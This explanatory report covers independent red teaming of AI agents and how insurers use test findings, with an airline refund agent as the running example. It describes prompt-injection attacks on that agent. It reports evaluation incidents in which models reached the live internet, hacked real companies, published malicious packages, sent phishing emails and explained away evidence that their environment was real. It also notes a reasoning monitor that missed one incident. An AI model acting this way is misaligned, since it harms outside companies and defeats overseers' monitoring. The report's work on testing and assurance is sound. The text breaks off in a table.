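# Independent red teaming of AI systems and its weight in insurance underwriting

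## AI insurance, red teaming and who does the testing

Red teaming an AI system means trying in a structured way to make it fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses. The company that builds or runs the system can use its own staff or an outside organisation. The results matter to insurers because a few now sell cover for losses that AI systems cause, and they need some idea of how a particular system behaves before they set a price. Many underwriters, who decide whether an insurer takes on a risk and on what terms, say they trust an outside check more than the applicant's own account. That preference is better established in cyber insurance than in AI insurance, where insurers still carry most of the risk without having tested anything.

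Suppose an airline runs an AI customer service agent built on an outside supplier's large language model. The agent answers questions about fares, looks up bookings, and pays refunds below a set amount without staff approval. The airline wants insurance in case the agent makes a mistake. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). An agent that can also move money could do more harm. A customer might persuade it to refund a ticket he never bought, or hide instructions in an email that make it reveal someone else's booking, which is known as prompt injection.

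The insurer can type questions into the chat window like anyone else, but it cannot see the airline's instructions to the agent, the filters on the agent's answers, how often staff step in, or the log of past mistakes. The airline knows these things or could find them out, but it also wants a cheap policy.

### From application to claim

The process starts with an application, usually through a broker, a firm that places insurance on the buyer's behalf. At this stage the underwriter decides whether the insurer wants this kind of risk at all, and what else to ask. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose questions for AI agents: whether customers deal with the system directly, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets, how open-ended its job is. They also want to know who in the company answers for AI risk and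 whether that person can explain the safeguards. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in the AI insurance business, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so the document is partly a prospectus for the market it describes.)

If the risk looks acceptable, the underwriter prepares a quote that sets a premium, a limit (the most the insurer will pay), a retention (the part of a loss the airline bears itself) and any conditions, such as fixing a known fault before cover begins. The core of the premium is an expected loss, which Trout and colleagues write as severity (what an incident costs) × probability (how often one happens per unit of use) × exposure (how much use there is). Suppose the airline's agent handles a million conversations a year and invents a discount in one of every 20,000, at a loss of $400 each time. The expected loss is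 50 × $400, or $20,000 a year. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, but the application form might look the same in both cases.

The policy then defines which events it covers. In November 2026, the US insurer Cowbell announced an AI liability policy that covers cases where an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate outputs, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Some policies are narrower and cover only a model that the buyer has declared, and only for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

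Policies commonly run for a year. At renewal, the underwriter makes the whole decision again, taking into account the year's claims record and any changes to the system. If a claim comes in before then, a claims adjuster, not the underwriter, usually determines whether the policy covers the loss. If the airline had moved its agent to a newer model in month four and that model had invented the discount, a clause limiting cover to declared models could have left the airline without a payout.

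### What each kind of check can answer

Along this path an underwriter may see the results of several kinds of check, and they answer different questions.

| Check | Question it answers | For the airline's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red teaming | How badly can the system fail when someone sets out to make it fail? | Testers pose as passengers and try to extract other people's bookings or refunds they are not owed |
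| Performance evaluation | How often does the system fail in the conditions it will meet in use, with no attacker? | Testers run thousands of ordinary fare questions and count the wrong answers |
| Penetration test | Can an authorised attacker get into the network or application? | Testers try to break into the booking database behind the agent |
| Audit | Do the controls that the company describes exist, and do they work as described? | An auditor checks that large refunds really do go to a member of staff |
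| Certification | Did the company or system meet a published standard when someone checked? | A certifying body confirms that the agent met the standard's requirements |

Red teaming and penetration testing overlap, and Trout and colleagues treat them as identical in some cases. They differ when the attack consists of ordinary sentences, as when a passenger talks the agent into an unearned refund without breaking into any system. Trout and colleagues add that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth, so testers need long conversations as well as a list of forbidden requests.

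For pricing, Trout and colleagues use performance evaluation to estimate how likely a loss is, and red teaming to estimate how severe it could be, such as the most sensitive record the agent will leak or the largest payment it will make without permission. An underwriter who treats a red team's success rate as a forecast of claims would be confusing severity with probability, since most users are not trying to break the agent.

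An underwriter can read a certificate quickly, but it doesn't determine the premium. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades on its own at a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The two may use the same model and safeguards but have very different risks of a claim.

### Who does the testing

The airline can test its own agent. Its staff know the system best and can try every new version before release. But their results, like the questionnaire answers, are self-assessment, meaning they are part of the account of its risk that the airline gives the insurer.

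The insurer can also do the testing itself or build it into the product. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026 with a plan to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could lose money if its checks are poor.

The work can also go to an independent tester, meaning an outside organisation that belongs to neither the tested company nor its insurer. This definition doesn't depend on who pays the tester, which may well be the tested company. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the UK alone, but few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service, and the quality of their work probably varies a lot.

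People in AI usually call such a firm a "third party", which is confusing in insurance. There the policyholder is the first party, and a third party is normally someone whom the policyholder has harmed and who then makes a claim. Cowbell's policy, for example, covers both "first-party losses and third-party claims", according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A payment that an AI agent sends to the wrong account is a first-party loss, and a customer's discrimination suit is a third-party claim. "Independent tester" is clearer than "third party", which Trout and colleagues use for both injured people and outside evaluators.

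### The market in late 2026

Most of the insurance that might pay for an AI loss is "silent cover", meaning general policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. Whether such a policy pays depends on older wording and on how the claimant frames the case. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, claims about a software defect tend to fall under technology errors-and-omissions insurance, those about a biased hiring tool under employment practices insurance, and those about leaked data under a cyber policy.

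The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in October 2026. Trout and colleagues give the same share for AI agents as of March 2026. Three of them work at Aon, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, which cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form removes coverage for all three when they arise from generative AI, another removes only personal and advertising injury,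 and a third removes injury and damage from products and completed work. The exclusions matter less for the airline, because an invented discount injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance was never the most likely policy to pay for it. They would matter more if an agent defamed another business. PYMNTS reports that Google faces a suit for at least $110 million over AI search summaries that allegedly defamed a solar company.

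AI exclusions are also less widely used so far than the number of filings suggests. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but it describes their rollout as limited. An insurer that files a form with a regulator can attach it to policies but doesn't have to. AIG, for example, told the Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for AI agents, and Fenwick reports broader "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and officers.

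As of 3 December 2026, AI exclusions were not yet widely adopted in cyber insurance, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the law firm Stewarts. The firm expects a typical cyber policy to help a business attacked by someone else's AI agent, but the policy of the business whose agent carried out the attack will not automatically cover that liability.

Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses. Insurers sell it as an addition to an existing policy, often with its own lower limit, or as a standalone policy. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to the Journal's report, and Trout and colleagues give the same ceiling for standalone policies. They estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much.

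*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which explicitly cover AI risks. It found that Munich Re specialises in model performance and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as real data move away from the training data), Armilla in AI liability and hallucination, and Coalition in deepfakes. The paper counted a threat as covered whenever an insurer's public material named it, which by its own account gives an upper bound, and the contracts may cover less. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging regulators to make insurers report AI cover separately, as US insurers already do for cyber. Without separate reporting, coverage limits and product launches are a better guide to the market's size than any premium total.

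*CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, following Beazley. Cowbell's policy, due on 1 January 2027, will extend standalone cover to small and medium-sized US firms. In October Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on it. He acknowledged that AI agents create some new exposures. Marsh has an interest in the dispute because it acts for buyers of insurance. Sellers of new AI policies also have an interest, and PYMNTS reports that some industry figures dismiss their warnings as overblown and part of a sales campaign. The market has not changed direction since October, and silent cover, optional exclusions and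 small affirmative limits still exist side by side.

Little of this cover is based on a test of the system. Trout and colleagues quote a remark that insurers' portfolio managers are "not asking those questions" and "have no data". By contrast, the Journal reports that insurers often base affirmative policies on simulation tests of how likely errors are, though that sounds more like performance evaluation than red teaming.

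### Short histories and changing systems

An underwriter has decades of accident data for the airline's vans but almost no claims data for its AI agent. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date" on an October earnings call (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Trout and colleagues count some 800 consumer suits in the US in 2025, up 140% in a year, but a suit that is still in court has no final cost for an underwriter to record.

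Waiting for more history would help less than it does in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and new uses and weaknesses appear about as fast. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events. But if the estimate is roughly right, an insurer that priced the airline's agent on 2023 incident rates would now overestimate its failure rate about fivefold. Meanwhile, the worst losses have been growing, from invented refund policies to wrongful death suits.

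An industry average also hides the differences that matter most in setting a price. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions, filters and human oversight. If an insurer charges both owners the same premium, it overcharges the careful one, who then has reason to leave, and undercharges the careless one. Insurers call this adverse selection. And the airline may rebuild its agent between renewals, so an assessment that was accurate in January can be wrong by June.

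Underwriters may be too confident in how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of respondents to a Lloyd's market survey thought their policyholders managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between these findings. However, the surveys asked different people different questions, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the gap is suggestive at most.

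With so little history, an underwriter who wants to price the airline's agent individually needs evidence about how the agent runs now. Trout and colleagues recommend regular performance evaluations and red teaming, for example every quarter, because old results become less informative as the system and the attacks on it change. They add that the depth of a test depends on how much access the applicant gives the testers.

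## How an independent red teaming engagement is scoped, run and reported

The airline could ask its own engineers to attack the refund agent, or it could hire an outside firm. The engineers begin with a large advantage because they already know the system and can test each new version, while an outside firm usually sees one version for a short time.

At the largest developers this lead is enormous. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, searched for security tests in which its models had reached the open internet and attacked real companies. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. For the three incidents it studied most closely, it re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with the evidence changed, and examined their internal activity for signs that they did not believe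 what they were writing. Hardly any outsider could have done this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practice as of December 2025, reports that most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user. It also proposes stricter practices for "frontier" (most capable) AI.

Outside evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often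 get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

In principle, insiders can also attack anything the company owns, but they tend to test for failures the company already has in mind. Anthropic's staff, for example, had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution among the permitted targets. Its models went wrong in roughly that situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company uses outside partners partly because their test environments are more diverse than those it could build alone. But a hired tester can attack only what the contract lists, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically meet a commitment while leaving critical risks unexamined.

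An engineer who finds a serious fault in the airline's agent a week before launch makes trouble for her colleagues and perhaps for herself. An outside tester has less to lose within the company and has a reputation to protect, though it may also want another contract or further access. The airline alone decides who sees its internal results, while the contract determines who sees the results of an outside test. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside work that relies on non-public information. Some evaluators still publish their reports in full on their own websites.

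Outside testers can report incidents that a developer's own review leaves out. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its evaluations. The model invented online identities, slipped malicious code into an existing software project and tried to trick the project's developers with phishing emails, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic had published the first results of its own review five days earlier. They described three other incidents but not this one, presumably because the Institute had run the test itself.

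The Institute had also given the model internet access on purpose, whereas most of Anthropic's own security evaluations keep the model offline and tell it so. This difference in set-up probably contributed more to the finding than any special skill on the Institute's part. The finding is limited because the model ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and because Anthropic had already described milder recklessness in earlier models. The test also reflects poorly on outside testing, since real developers received the phishing emails.

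### Choosing what to test

The scope of an engagement defines which systems, versions and kinds of harm it covers, and what access and how much time the testers get. Many of the limits on a red team report come from choices the client and the red team make about scope before testing begins.

The testers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests leading models for security risks, describes an evaluation it built around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. The airline might worry about dishonest passengers, outsiders who hide instructions in emails, and its own staff. If it lists only the passengers, the testers may never try an email, and a clean result won't show whether the system can resist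 that kind of attack. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, so an outside reader often can't tell which attackers the testers ignored.

The scope next specifies the system and version to be tested. The airline might run a public chat agent and a second agent for its staff, with a higher refund limit and fewer filters. If testers attack only the public agent, their findings can be accurate for that agent but mislead the insurer about the airline as a whole. The same can happen when testers work on a copy of the agent and the airline later relaxes a filter on the live one, connects a new tool, or changes which model handles which question. Parts that pass when tested separately may also fail when combined. For example, a model that refuses a bad request in a chat window may carry it out as one step in a long task. Brundage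 and colleagues call these abstraction errors, which include cases where a company guards its public product well but leaves its internal systems exposed.

The airline's model supplier has probably done its own red teaming, but a test of the bare model would not have covered the airline's refund tool. Sending the insurer that report instead of an independent one would therefore leave a gap. The law blog InsureReinsure, writing about AI that insurers themselves buy, warns against relying solely on a vendor's red teaming claims, because the buyer's own data and modifications can create new weaknesses.

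Testers' access falls roughly into three levels. With black-box access, they send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can modify the model. Grey-box access is in between, and might include samples of training and testing logs and permission to switch off the safeguards. The airline cannot offer white-box access to a model it rents, but it can show testers its own instructions, filters and logs, which is far more than the insurer sees.

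A reader also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards to learn the worst case if they fail. Such a result can look alarming but describe the product inaccurately. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents from its review.

The rules of engagement then set out what testers may attack, by what means, when they must stop and whom they should call. The airline can authorise tests of its own systems, but the model belongs to the supplier, whose terms of service may forbid the prompts a red team sends. Researchers fear account suspensions or legal reprisals for good-faith tests, according to Brundage and colleagues, who propose "safe harbours", meaning legal or contractual protection for testers who keep to disclosed rules. The airline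 will probably also insist on dummy bookings and a payment system that moves no money. That protects passengers, but it means testers cannot learn how the bank's own checks would handle a fraudulent refund.

The length of the engagement and the length of each run both affect what a test can find. Irregular says it typically has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which usually means running thousands of simulations. In the incidents that Anthropic uncovered, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tester who stopped every run after two hours would probably have missed them and reported in good faith that nothing happened.

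Last, the two sides need a scale for rating how serious each finding is. Brundage and colleagues know of no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. When Anthropic rated its models' behaviour in the incidents from red to green, it called the ratings subjective. A scale borrowed from network security would probably put a leaked booking near the top and an invented $400 discount near the bottom, even though the insurer may expect to pay for fifty of those discounts a year. The sides should agree on the scale before testing starts, because a company that has already seen the results has an incentive to argue that a critical fault is only moderate. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting metrics and success criteria in advance for audits in general.

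### From draft findings to final report

When the attacks end, the testers write up draft findings and the company gets a chance to answer them, which is fair because testers make mistakes. The airline might show that a "leaked" booking was dummy data, or that a refund the testers thought they had obtained was still awaiting staff approval. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to respond at fixed points in the process, with their objections and the testers' replies recorded, and arbitration if they can't agree. Without a record, a reader can't tell a corrected error from a finding that the company persuaded the testers to soften.

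Then the company fixes what it can. InsureReinsure recommends a remediation plan with deadlines, responsible people and follow-up tests. Brundage and colleagues explain that most of their sample conclusions are favourable because the company can usually fix problems before publication. The final report may therefore describe the agent only in its repaired state, but the earlier state is also useful to an insurer. If testers needed ten minutes to extract a refund in March, that is some evidence of how carefully the airline builds its systems, even if the same trick fails in April.

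A retest is too easy if testers repeat only the prompts that worked before, because the airline can pass by blocking those prompts. Anthropic's follow-up work is more informative because the company rebuilt the situation and tested other models in it. In a simulated version of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. This is an improvement, but the fault is not fixed. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

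A retest is worth even less if the company has trained its model on the tester's questions. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the tester's consent. They also suggest planting marker data in the test set so testers can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

The final report goes to whoever the contract names. Some companies run the exercise through their lawyers because, in the US, attorney-client privilege may protect the findings if the main purpose was to obtain legal advice and the communications stayed confidential. InsureReinsure stresses that this protection is not automatic. A company that wants to keep its report confidential has a reason not to show it to an underwriter.

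### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. In its first pass, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in an environment belonging to Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

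In the first exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

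A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August, when Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an evaluation nonprofit that had agreed to conduct an outside investigation. The first scan had missed that whole set of transcripts, so preparing for METR's review exposed a gap in the internal one before METR had read anything.

Other developers had used the same vendor. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a case and that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three company systems in May. The four companies' disclosures came out over seven weeks. Irregular says that they all concern the same issue and that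 it told the developers in late July.

Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would tell us about the models' capabilities, while one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. That seems about half right. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic describes three scenarios in its July report alone, so the common factor was probably the open internet connection. The models also behaved differently once they were online.

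Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but withdrew part of that assessment after more work. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

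An insurer that covered all four developers could have faced claims from all of them because of one vendor's mistake in testing that was meant to reduce risk. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

#### Isolation

The obvious precaution is to cut the test off from the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone verifies the seal before every evaluation. The testers first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision. They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that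 cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. They also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.

A monitor should also watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area. Such departures are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are already full of permitted hacking. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. But another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

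Isolating a system makes its tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. The UK case gives this some support, since the Institute saw what Mythos 5 would do online by letting it go online. The airline faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its agent normally reads real emails and pays real refunds, and each connection the testers replace with a dummy makes the test safer but slightly less like the live service.

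#### Indemnity and the tester's own insurance

An indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses that the other suffers, is supposed to settle in advance who pays if a test harms somebody. Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other, because Irregular ran the environment with the open connection, while Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards and a prompt that wrongly said there was no internet. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that statement is about engineering practice. Neither Anthropic, in its July account, nor Irregular, in its own, mentioned who will compensate the affected companies. Martin reported in August that legal liability remained an open question, and that neither the developers nor Irregular would say whether any victim was considering legal action.

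An indemnity is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. Irregular has about 35 employees and has raised $80 million, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It is small compared with its clients, and its funding may be small compared with the cost of a serious data breach. Brundage and colleagues worry that testers may face liability out of proportion to their fees and turn down the riskiest systems, where outside testing is most useful. They favour some legal protection for testers, provided that either the developer or the tester remains liable for the harm.

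The tester's own insurance can fill part of that gap. A red team would normally want professional cover for errors in its work and cyber cover for damage to other people's systems. A client should check the exclusions in both, because insurers often exclude deliberate acts and a red team's attacks are deliberate. The law firm Stewarts does not expect a typical cyber policy to automatically cover a business whose own AI agent attacked someone else. These details also matter to the airline's insurer, because a careless test of the refund agent could lead to a claim on the airline's policy.

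### What an outsider needs from the report

Irregular published its account of the incidents as a blog post. An academic complained to The Record that the post gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for checking them, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The same criticism would apply to a test report with the same omissions.

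Brundage and colleagues set out what an audit report should contain, and AEF-1 adds disclosures about the tester and the conditions of the test. Putting these together with the stages above, a red team report that an underwriter could rely on would state at least:

- who did the testing, who paid, and what other ties the tester has to the company;
- the threat model, with any harms the testers left out and the reason, such as cost or a refusal of access;
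- the exact system, version and configuration, and whether customers use the same one;
- the type of access, and whether the safeguards were on;
- the dates, the working days and the number and length of attempts;
- the severity scale, and whether the sides agreed on it before testing;
- every serious finding, including those that the company has since fixed, with the company's objections;
- what the testers tried again after the fixes, and what happened;
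- the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the tester's reservations;
- the changes to the system that would make the conclusions out of date;
- any limits that the contract placed on publication.

Few outsiders will see the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other readers would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. It makes sense to withhold some details, because someone could use a complete account of how to defraud the airline's agent to commit the fraud.

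Summary letters and certificates can leave out much of what the full report contains. Suppose the testers obtained an unearned refund in 14 of 200 attempts, and the airline then fixed the fault they had used. The full report would give both numbers, the method and the result of the retest. A summary letter might state that no critical findings remain open, which would be equally true of an agent that had resisted all 200 attempts. A certificate might give only the name of a standard and a date. Brundage and colleagues would like certificates to name the model version and safety configuration they depend on and to lapse when these change materially, but they concede that there is no consensus yet on what counts as material. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use an applicant's audit report, where there is one, to speed up underwriting. A letter or certificate would also speed it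 up, but would give the underwriter much less to check.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reports can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's own statements. The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety and security, in which red teaming is one of several methods.

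| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
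| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, inspections of hardware and buildings | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the experts, or a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

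Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the top two levels depended on significant investment starting soon, and they consider the costs very uncertain.

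An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would not expect to notice a second system that the company never mentioned, or a written procedure that staff ignore. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they consider it meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone.

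At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff about how they actually make decisions, and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to lie could still pass. Only the top two levels aim to catch deliberate deception, and a very sophisticated scheme might still succeed at AAL-3.

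The Irregular incidents show that taking something on trust is risky even when nobody is lying. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, both companies believed it, and nobody checked the connection. METR has unusually deep access for its investigation of the incidents. It can review transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Its access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it concerns one set of events and not the whole company.

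The levels are better suited to the developer of a large model than to the airline. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, at $300,000, would cost 15 times the airline's expected yearly loss if its agent invents a discount in one of every 20,000 conversations, and more than the expected yearly loss if it does so in one of every 2,000. An airline with only that risk to insure would sensibly buy a shorter and narrower test, but its insurer would then have to accept more of the airline's account without independent evidence.

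## How underwriters use an outside report

Suppose the airline buys a short, narrow red team test of its refund agent, and its broker attaches the report to the application. The underwriter can use the findings to decide whether to offer cover, what the airline must fix first and which losses to exclude, and then to set a price. Few AI insurers publish how they turn findings into policy terms. Trout and colleagues give the fullest account, but much of it describes what insurers should do, not what they do now.

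### From a finding to a policy term

An underwriter first decides whether the applicant is eligible for cover. Trout and colleagues expect an applicant's staff to know, among other practices, the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process input from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate outside the company or make important changes inside it. The airline's agent has all three, because it reads passengers' emails, looks up their bookings and pays refunds. The underwriter could learn that from the application form, and she can learn from the red team report whether testers could exploit the combination. If they hid an instruction in an email and the agent sent them a stranger's itinerary, she has good reason to decline or to ask for a redesign. If they tried for a week and failed, she has some reason to go on to a quote, provided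 the scope included emails.

An insurer can also require a certificate before offering cover. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to encourage recognition of certain standards and possibly to make them a minimum requirement for insurance. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover equipment, and lawmakers later wrote it into law.

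If a fault is serious but repairable, the underwriter can make the repair a condition of cover, which the London market calls a "subjectivity". Suppose the testers persuaded an airline's agent to issue a refund to a card that had not been used to buy a ticket. The airline could add a sentence to the agent's instructions forbidding such refunds, or it could change the payment system to reject them even if the agent requests them. The second repair is worth more to an insurer because it still works when a passenger manipulates the agent. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between defences against prompt injection. Some, such as CaMeL, keep the agent's commands separate from the data it reads, which gives firm guarantees, while others try to detect attacks and can miss a clever one. The condition should therefore specify what kind of repair the insurer expects and who will retest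 it before the start date.

If the airline can't finish the repair in time, the underwriter can exclude that loss until the repair passes a retest. Other exclusions have little to do with the airline's own results. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the business market for these models and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders. That exclusion could remove much of the cover the airline wanted. An invented discount is a hallucination, so the insurer could blame the rented model, while the airline would blame its own out-of-date fare table. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell these two causes apart without proper logs. A red team report could help settle the argument if the testers recorded whether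 the agent still invented discounts after they corrected the table.

The findings probably affect the limit most directly. Suppose the testers noticed that nothing stops the agent from paying refunds all night, and calculated that a fraudster could take $500,000 before staff came in. The underwriter might offer $1 million of cover overall but only $100,000 for fraudulent refunds. Or the airline could cap refunds at $20,000 a night and ask for the full limit.

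The deductible, which the airline's quote calls the retention, matters more for small, frequent losses. Its effect depends on how the policy counts them. Fifty invented discounts of $400 come to $20,000. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing if each discount counts as a separate loss, but $15,000 if all fifty count as one loss because they share a cause. Trout and colleagues want policies to settle this in advance, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. Here too, testers who trace a failure to its cause help both sides, by giving them evidence of whether losses share a cause.

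### The premium formula

To the expected loss (severity × probability × exposure), Trout and colleagues add three adjustments and a profit margin. They call the result schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The figures in the last column below are invented. They assume that the airline's agent has grown busier and now makes rarer but costlier mistakes.

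| Term | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
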